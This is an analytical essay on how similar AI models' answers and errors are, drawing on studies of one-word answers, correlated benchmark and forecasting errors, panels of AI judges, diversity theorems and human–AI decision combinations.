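One-word answers can be compared directly, without interpreting a similarity score. In the October 2026 version of *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models (up from 44 in two earlier versions) 96 prompts of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all answers. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak", and for tools, 95% were "hammer". In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

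Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given the answers of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂(share of other models' answers that match)

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models give it and 3 bits if an eighth do. Parikh adds a small correction so that an answer no other model gives still gets a finite score. The average scores ran from 1.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's small model Phi-4. The most conventional models were mostly large companies' polished assistants. Removing the small models didn't reduce the overall sameness.

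Word frequency alone does not explain the top answers. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 vegetable answers were "potato", while 92% were "carrot". When models did not give the top answer, they tended to give the same second choice. Of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", 91% were "mustard".

Telling models to be different increased variety only somewhat. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were "durian". Schaeffer and colleagues told models to be a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically reliable amount. Different instructions are the cheapest way for builders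 to add variety, and a buyer who relies on them should expect a gain of roughly this size.

Unlike the metaphor study, the census compares models with people. For 20 categories, Parikh used published surveys that record the first example people thought of. The models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers on average, while people's most common answer made up 36% of theirs. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of people thought of an oak first when naming a tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers.

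One exception was countries, where 66% of the people named the United States because they lived there. The surveys covered American undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader population would probably have given more varied answers. The people also listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one word.

Tests of *divergent thinking*, in which the task is to produce many unusual ideas, point the same way. According to a newspaper report by 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, Emily Wenger of Duke University tested 22 models and 102 people. The models' ideas were more original than people's when judged one at a time, but they were also more alike. Both could happen if, for example, a test asked for uses of a brick and scored each idea by how few people thought of it. If all 22 models proposed grinding the brick into pigment, and only one person in a hundred did, every model would score high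 for originality despite having the same idea. The report gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unclear from it.

The census shows that if a user wants a range of options, consulting several assistants adds less than consulting several people would. None of this shows that models make the same mistakes, since "oak" and "durian" are correct answers.

### Where the sameness starts

Developers build a chatbot in stages. *Pretraining* on a huge body of text produces a *base model*, which only continues whatever text it receives. *Supervised fine-tuning* on example requests with good answers then teaches it to behave like an assistant. Later stages reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Many researchers had blamed these later stages for making models repetitive, since a model trained to please everyone may settle on safe answers.

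*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, August 2026) traced the sameness to an earlier stage of training. It used two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. For most requests, average similarity was already above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages raised it only a little. But different ideas also score about 0.7 on the stricter baseline, so this part of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

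Their experiments with metaphors don't depend on such scores. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 ordinary examples plus 30 that taught it the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 concerned the five test topics, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. On four of the five, the fine-tuned model still clearly favoured one metaphor, so that preference must have come from pretraining.

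Fortier and colleagues next added one example for each topic. If it used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison came to make up 48% to 92% of the model's answers. If it used the model's sixth favourite, the share was only 1% to 12%. A food metaphor that the model would never have produced, such as "time is a sandwich", did not take hold from a single example. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared preference but not introduce one. That is too strong, because in their own follow-up the odd metaphor for time took hold after five to seven repetitions, so developers can teach a model new habits by repeating an example.

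They also got the sameness out of base models directly. When a base model simply had to finish the sentence "Time is a…", its answers varied widely and included a rubber band and a worm. When the text before it began with "Sure! Happy to help.", in the manner of an assistant, its answers narrowed sharply. The most common answers from three base models were:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
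|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

The three developers' models favour the same metaphor for doubt and for language, but not for the other three topics, so a model can repeat itself without repeating other models. The tests covered only small models and metaphors on five topics, and the fine-tuning experiments used a single base model.

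Parikh's census tested base models on more categories. Among the words that the 105 models most often chose, the base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the model, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that share in the largest of these models, OLMo 3.1 32B, though it did make the model choose the favourite more often. Some habits do seem to arrive with fine-tuning, however. The OLMo base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 tries, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%.

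Further training can also make models built from the same base less alike. DeepSeek developed V3-0324 and V3.2 from the same base, according to the company's release notes. V3-0324 scores 1.61 bits in the census and V3.2 scores 3.23, which makes V3.2 the third least conventional of the 105 models. Much of the gap comes from V3.2 sampling its answers more widely, since the gap shrinks when both models have to give their single most likely word.

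### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of how alike models' errors are. It used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another run by the company Hugging Face. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so to measure shared mistakes, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

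On Helm, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any link between the two.

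The chance rate assumes that a model that misses a question picks blindly among the wrong options. Test-writers try to make wrong options tempting, though, and some tempt more than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of those who miss a question and the other two attract 15% each. Two strangers who both miss it will agree with probability

0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535

or 53.5%, without having anything in common except the question. So part of the 60% may reflect the questions rather than the models, in the same way that part of the similarity between metaphors reflects the request. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to the truth. They did not measure how often two people who miss these questions choose the same wrong option. Without that figure, the 60% cannot show that people would make more independent checkers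 than a second model.

The agreement has practical effects whatever its cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. They also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those may have been poor candidates whom any employer would reject. In a related simulation, the firms hired best when they all used the newest and most accurate models, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did.

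Even when two models fail on the same question, their wrong answers can differ, which reveals the error. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of October 2025 on 500 everyday calculations, and they got between 45% and 63% right. The models often failed on the same questions (the correlations between them in correctness were about 0.40 to 0.65), but they tended to make different types of error. For example, one question asked what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The correct answer was $53,892.27, but ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave $53,906.50 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave $53,890.45. A client who compared any two of these answers would know that at least one was wrong. Most of the researchers work for the calculator company that supplied the questions and answers, and they marked an answer wrong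 if it differed in the last digit. Even so, the result shows that how alike models' mistakes look depends on the kind of question, since a multiple-choice question with three wrong options allows far fewer different mistakes than a question whose answer is a sum of money.

### Shared errors in forecasting

Forecasts are more relevant here than exam answers because the argument about people concerns uncertain futures. In May 2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models on 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict public events. Each model's error on a question was its predicted probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model that gave a 30% chance to an event that happened had an error of −0.7.

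The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The models were GPT-4o, a version of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were already old when the study came out. They may have learned some outcomes during training, but when Spiro removed the 154 questions where this seemed likely, the correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.78.

Spiro takes this to mean that the three models amount to one oracle with some noise. The number can't support that conclusion by itself, because the same outcome enters both errors. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and never speak to each other. Each names a probability at random, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's guesses have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

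0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

This is higher than 0.77, even though their forecasts are independent. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group, every question has the same outcome, so the outcome can't create a correlation.

For comparison, Spiro gives a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on choosing the best members of a crowd. That range does not come from people answering these 568 questions. If people's errors were scored Spiro's way, their correlations would usually be much higher than 0.3, because their errors, like the models', would depend on a shared outcome. The human range therefore probably reflects a different kind of task or calculation. Spiro's claim that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's has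 no good support until someone scores individual people on the same questions.

The same study has better evidence of a shared mistake, which is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The 0.77 correlation doesn't include this shared bias, because a correlation ignores each model's average error. The bias may come from people. Before ChatGPT's release, the website's human forecasters had overestimated in much the same topics as the models, though Spiro could compare only five topics and the match was borderline statistically significant. If the models learned the bias from human writing, a person with ordinary habits of thought may share it.

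The website's combined human forecast was nevertheless much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. The models had only the question and a short background text, while the human forecasters could follow the news.

### Capability and later systems

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Their statistical fit for Helm implies that when two average models from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average and falls to about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. On the Hugging Face data, agreement rises only from about 40% for average models to 45% for models one standard deviation more accurate. Kim and colleagues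 note that Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025 with a measure that also takes account of how confident models are in each answer.

The trend could come partly from how models are tested. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have a mistake in the answer key. Two weak models both miss 280 of the sound questions and give the same wrong answer to half of them. Two strong models both miss 40 of the sound questions and also give the same wrong answer to half. If all four models give the true answer to the 20 faulty questions, the marking counts those as shared errors. The weak pair agrees on 160 of 300 errors, or 53%, and the strong pair on 40 of 60, or 67%. The strong models look more alike, although they agree on real mistakes as often as the weak ones do. Very hard questions with one tempting wrong answer would have a similar effect, because they make up a larger share of what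 strong models miss.

These figures also compare strong and weak models at one time rather than across generations. Parikh's census does cover successive generations, but it measures word choices, not mistakes. Across six major developers, newer models were slightly more conventional than older ones. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier (large or small), the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. Within the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, models tended to become more conventional over the years, though not at every release. Claude models did too at first, but several in the fifth generation were less conventional again. Developers' choices seem able to increase or reduce this kind of sameness.

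The old tests will also stop working as models improve. Two models that each score 98% on 1,000 questions miss 20 apiece. If ten of those are the same, the agreement rate is based on only ten questions, and one different answer changes it by ten percentage points. Measuring whether the strongest systems make the same mistakes will require harder questions. The leading systems now also work for hours on a single task and can go wrong at any of hundreds of steps. Anthropic's finding that failures on longer tasks are more random is a reason to doubt that agreement on exam questions carries over to such work.

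How much we can infer about AGI from the likeness of today's models depends on how developers build AGI. If later systems still learn mostly from public text using the same training methods, they will probably inherit the common preferences that Fortier and colleagues found in base models. They will have less in common if each learns largely from its own experiments, customers and machines, since two systems that have run different factories for a year will have seen different failures. All of these studies tested models that developers had built to be good, popular or cheap. None of the researchers trained a model to make different mistakes from another model, so their results show how alike models are when nobody is trying to make them differ.

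## Why a group of similar judges knows less than its size suggests

A company that asks ten AI models instead of one hopes that their mistakes will cancel out. The more correlated the mistakes are, the less they cancel, and a short calculation shows that even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose n judges each estimate the value of the same house. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. Over many houses each judge's errors average zero and have the same variance, σ². The correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the group's average error contains n terms of σ², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair, all divided by n²:

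variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If m judges made independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of judges, which is how many independent judges would do as well:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges whose errors correlate at 0.77 count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent judges. As more judges are added, the count approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so no number of these judges counts as more than 1.3. Ten judges at a correlation of 0.2 count as about 3.6.

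| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to correct for the tendency of people in the same neighbourhood to give similar answers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

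Spiro found the figure of 0.77 for three forecasting models, and much of it could arise because all three forecasts of an event are compared with the same outcome. The effective number of 1.2 therefore means that averaging the forecasts removes little of their error, but it doesn't mean that the models had the same information.

Developers use panels of AI judges to mark other models' answers. These panels give a cleaner test because the questions have known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority label from a hundred people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected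 if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% if the errors had been independent.

Kohli also estimated that a panel of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of questions. By the formula, that means a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16 between people. Most studies of AI errors lack a human comparison like this, but it favours people because the right answer was defined as the majority answer of the same hundred people. The majority therefore can't be wrong on any question, while all nine models can.

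Newer models make more accurate judges, but their errors are more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy at picking the better of two answers. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open models, each used with two styles of prompt, made ten judges whose errors correlated at 0.21. These were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, but they were right less than two thirds of the time. Ignoring the correlation can also make comparisons of two AI systems misleading. In one category of questions, a test that treated every vote as separate evidence declared one set of answers significantly better in 79% of trials, compared with 52% for a test that counted each question once.

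Judges built by different people can share errors too. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a study of COVID-19 forecasts, the average of 28 models that were each only 5% better than a simple baseline would be close to perfect if their errors were unbiased and independent. The real ensemble of COVID-19 models, which came from many research groups, was about 13% better than the baseline.

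### When a weaker judge helps a stronger one

The effective number assumes equally good judges, whereas the case for people has to hold when AI is better. Let the AI's typical error (its standard deviation) be s and the person's be h. Suppose a user gives the person's estimate a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w. The combined error then has a variance of

(1 − w)²s² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)ρsh

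and the weight that makes this smallest is

w = (s² − ρsh) / (s² + h² − 2ρsh)

The bottom line is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive. The person therefore gets a positive weight only if s² is greater than ρsh, which means

ρ < s/h

Giving the person's judgment a small weight reduces the effect of the AI's own error but adds some of the error they share. If the person's errors are much larger than the AI's, even a weak correlation between their errors makes the added error larger than the reduction.

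With s = 1, h = 2 and ρ = 0.2, the person gets 0.6/4.2, or 14%, of the weight, and the variance falls by about 9%. If h is 5, the limit s/h is 0.2, which equals ρ, so the person gets no weight.

The next table keeps the person's typical error at 2 and improves the AI.

| AI's typical error | Correlation must be below | Fall in variance if ρ = 0.2 | Fall in variance if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 50% |
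| 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 4% |

A person's contribution shrinks as AI improves, and it disappears unless their errors are nearly independent of the AI's. If the errors are fully independent, the contribution never reaches zero, and even a 4% contribution may be worth paying for when the stakes are high and the person's opinion costs little.

Adding more people doesn't change the limit on ρ. Averaging many people cancels their private errors but leaves the error each of them shares with the AI, so if one person fails the test, a thousand people like her fail it too. If they pass, having more people helps a great deal, and so does having people who differ from one another. With s = 1, h = 2 and ρ = 0.2 as before, adding ten people instead of one lowers the variance of the best combination by 15% if their errors correlate with one another at 0.5, and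 by about 38% if they correlate at 0.1. In this example, the greater differences among the people more than double the gain, although each person is still half as accurate as the AI.

A user has to know s, h and ρ roughly to get any of this benefit. With s = 1, h = 2 and ρ = 0.2, simply averaging the AI's estimate with one person's gives a variance 45% higher than the AI's alone. The three numbers also differ between kinds of question, so someone the formula excludes on routine cases may deserve a large weight on unusual ones.

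Above the limit, the best weight for the person's answer is negative. If people make the same mistakes as the AI but larger ones, the gap between the two answers shows the direction of the shared mistake, so a user can still improve the AI's answer by moving it slightly away from the person's. At s = 1, h = 5 and ρ = 0.6, moving it by a tenth of the gap lowers the variance by 20%.

### Choosing a team of models

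The condition applies equally to a weak AI model that assists a strong one, and Hossain and colleagues provide a test. They added five open models, averaging 66% accuracy, to six leading ones averaging 89%. The effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were barely better than the open ones (68% against 65%). There the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%, against 67.3% for the six leading models and 68.0% for the top three. The sets had only 400 and 300 questions, so the 1.8-point gap between the top three and the mixed panel on the first set amounts to about seven questions. Still, both results are in the direction the formula predicts.

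A group's effective number is therefore a poor guide to whom to consult, since a panel's members can be very independent but still judge badly. The accuracy of its individual members is also a poor guide. Suppose a house is worth $300,000. If two valuers both say $320,000, their average is wrong by $20,000. If two others say $270,000 and $326,000, each is further off than either of the first two, but their average of $298,000 is wrong by only $2,000.

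Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out when this matters for AI models that answer true-or-false questions. If the models' errors are independent, the best team of any size is simply the most accurate models. If the errors are correlated, the team's error rate has a floor that no number of models can get below. For equally accurate models, the floor is

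Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Here α is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average ρ of 0.55 on medical questions. At that correlation, if every model is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of even infinitely many models will be wrong about 13% of the time.

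The researchers then chose teams from twelve models. Their method adds one model at a time, choosing the one that supplies the most new information about the right answer, given the models already in the team. On the medical questions, a team of five chosen this way was wrong 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one run the team contained two OpenAI models and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, and the weakest was right only 72.9% of the time. Ranking by accuracy instead picked four OpenAI models in a row. A diverse team of individually weaker models can therefore make fewer errors, but the difference here was less than a percentage point. A third method, which penalised overlap between models' answers more heavily, picked two much weaker models early on, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

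Forecasting shows the same trade-off. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 questions about public events. The best combination used two forecasts from an open model that they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but removing it lowered the combination's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could substitute for the other.

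Aitchison and colleagues work for a forecasting company, gave no confidence intervals, and chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, so the size of these gains is uncertain, though the ranking is more plausible. The result also bears on the price of human judgement, because the outside models that helped were another company's model and a specially trained one, and a buyer could rent one and train the other instead of hiring people.

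### Groups that search for solutions

Averaging suits estimates and forecasts, but designing a bridge or finding a proof is a search, in which one person's partial solution becomes another's starting point. The best-known argument for diversity, a theorem Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, concerns this kind of work. They summarized it as "diversity trumps ability".

For example, a problem might have four possible solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Xu can improve A or B to C, but can't improve C. Yan can improve C to D, but can't improve A or B. Anyone who starts at D stays there. If each starts equally often from every solution, Xu averages 3.25 and Yan averages 2.75, so Xu is better at the problem. Two people like Xu still average 3.25, because the second gets stuck where the first did. Xu and Yan together always reach D, so they average 4.

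Hong and Page's theorem compares two teams drawn from a large pool, one picked at random and one made up of the best individuals. Suppose the pool contains 500 people like Xu and 500 like Yan. The ten ablest are all like Xu and get stuck at C. A random ten includes both kinds about 99.8% of the time, so it nearly always finds D. The theorem assumes that one kind of person is ablest, but that nobody finds the best solution from every starting point. Wherever someone gets stuck before reaching the best solution, somebody else in the pool must be able to improve on the result. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when they see it, and that the pool is large enough for the top team to consist entirely of the ablest kind.

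The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called Hong and Page's arguments fundamentally flawed and an example of the misuse of mathematics. She wrote that their theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected, since its assumptions already guarantee that the random team can solve everything and the top team can't. She also attributed the success of the diverse teams in their computer simulations to randomness. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity explains that success better than randomness. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson's criticism and rejects Page's reply to her. It gives counterexamples that arise without some of the theorem's assumptions, and uses revised assumptions to prove the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity.

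The simulation results also depend on the kind of problem. In Hong and Page's version, the values of neighbouring solutions are random, so finding a good solution doesn't help locate a better one. Patrick Grim and colleagues reported in 2019 that the result can fail when the values are less random, where skill at one problem is more likely to carry over to the next. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than ability when a group estimates a quantity, and less when it solves hard technical problems.

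Thompson is right that the theorem contains little more than its assumptions, so its relevance depends on whether they hold. The assumption that the top ten are copies of one person is absurd for human teams but quite realistic for AI, because a firm that wants ten of the best workers can run ten copies of the best model. The crucial assumption is that someone in the pool can make progress wherever the best model gets stuck. That someone need not be human, and the best model will get stuck in fewer places as models improve. The group must also be able to tell that the new solution is better, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and much harder for a company's strategy.

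### When every firm picks the better algorithm

A shared system can also be a bad choice for a group even though it is the right choice for each member. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for firms that hire from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every firm that uses it the same ranking.

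This example uses one of the standard models of noisy rankings for which the result holds. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A ranking's probability is multiplied by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The factor is 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm, so recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average worth of each firm's hire.

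| | Firm 2 uses recruiters | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses recruiters** | 62.1 for both | Firm 1: 61.4, Firm 2: 63.8 |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | Firm 1: 63.8, Firm 2: 61.4 | 61.8 for both |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 61.8, although both would have got 62.1 with recruiters. The loss arises without any accident or sudden failure of the algorithm. If the firm that chooses second uses the same ranking as the first, it gets the candidate whom that ranking put second, whereas with its own ranking it could pick up a good candidate whom the first firm undervalued.

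The loss in this example is only half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is a little more accurate. Two papers from 2026 suggest that such losses are usually limited. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, when firms choose rationally whether to share an algorithm, having that option can do only modest harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* derives an exact limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that sharing doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. Both results concern hiring, so they don't cover a bank and its auditor, where one system has to catch the other's errors.

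*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also simulates firms sharing one algorithm that combines many independent estimates of each candidate. These firms did best, slightly ahead of firms with separate algorithms, and firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worst. One system can therefore serve a whole market well if it draws on many independent judgements. Both people and separately trained models could supply some of these judgements.

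## Whether people improve the results of stronger AI systems

A person can improve the results of a stronger AI system if the two make sufficiently different mistakes. An experiment testing whether people actually do this has to compare the combination with the better of the two working alone. If a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly, an AI system 80%, and the doctor using the AI system 70%, the AI has helped the doctor, but patients would be better off with the AI alone.

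Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (both figures are *Hedges' g*, which corrects for small samples).

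When people did better than AI on their own, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when AI did better, adding people made the results worse by 0.54. Both outcomes appeared in one experiment, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs. The interface was the same for both tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

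Most of the systems in those experiments were not chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, people or AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average result for people working with AI would be at about the 36th percentile of the results of the better of the two.

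Only about 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage. The analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably used models that have since been surpassed. The baseline is also strict, because an experimenter can see afterwards whether the person or the AI was better, but a user often can't know in advance. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies found that giving a person the final say over a stronger AI usually reduces accuracy.

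### Overriding and voting

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision. This requires the person to tell good advice from bad, a different skill from solving the problem. Alternatively, the person and the AI can answer separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with a rule that combines independent judgments, using ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions about skin lesions, deepfakes, fake reviews, rearrests and other matters. The rule accepts an answer if one person and the AI reach it independently. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The rule was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets,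 by 4.45 percentage points on average.

The difference came from the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. People who saw correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time, while independent tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it 80% of the time and tie-breakers only 47%. Per 100 cases, these averages give roughly the following numbers of correct decisions:

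| First person and AI disagree | Cases | Person decides after seeing AI's answer | Second person breaks the tie | Always follow AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 | 21 |
| AI is wrong | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21 |

People mostly kept their own answer whether or not the AI was right. That protected them from the AI's errors, but it was right more often than they were. The tie-breakers did better because they only had to solve the problem.

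However, the tie-breakers did no better than always following the AI would have. The figures are rounded averages over very different tasks, and in some datasets the voting rule did beat AI alone. On average, though, independent judgement seems to have recovered the accuracy lost through overrides but added little more. One reason is that people shared some of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was right less than half the time.

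Voting also takes more labor, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. It fails when people know almost nothing about the task. On one set of hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, little better than chance. In three tests on those reviews, voting did worse than advice that came with an explanation.

In medicine, studies have found that people trust AI both too little and too much. In a study with six diagnostic cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for physicians with their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), which reports the scores for comparison with a later model. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that did much better than they did. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis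 with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians sometimes made the opposite mistake and gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. That study's largest gains over unaided physicians were on ultra-rare diseases, where the physicians had been weakest.

An employer can also divide the work so that people and AI each do the parts they are better at. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 analysis, division of labour was associated with better results relative to the stronger party. But the experimenters who divided the work may also have chosen tasks that suited it, so the division may not have caused the better results.

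### Doctors and language models

The best evidence that people can improve the results of stronger AI comes from written medical cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 cases from an online platform where physicians had entered 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses without seeing any AI answer. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

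The researchers then combined the lists by scoring each diagnosis. On each list, a diagnosis scored the source's weight divided by its rank, and the diagnosis with the highest total across lists came first. Each model had its own weight, while all physicians had the same weight. They set the weights using some of the cases and tested them on the rest.

Suppose a model has a weight of 0.6 and lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. A physician with a weight of 0.4 lists only the clot. Pneumonia scores 0.6 and the clot scores 0.6/2 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the clot comes first. If the model were much better than the physician and the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, pneumonia would score 0.8 and the clot 0.6, so pneumonia would stay first. In this example, the physician changes which diagnosis comes first only if the physician's weight is more than half the model's.

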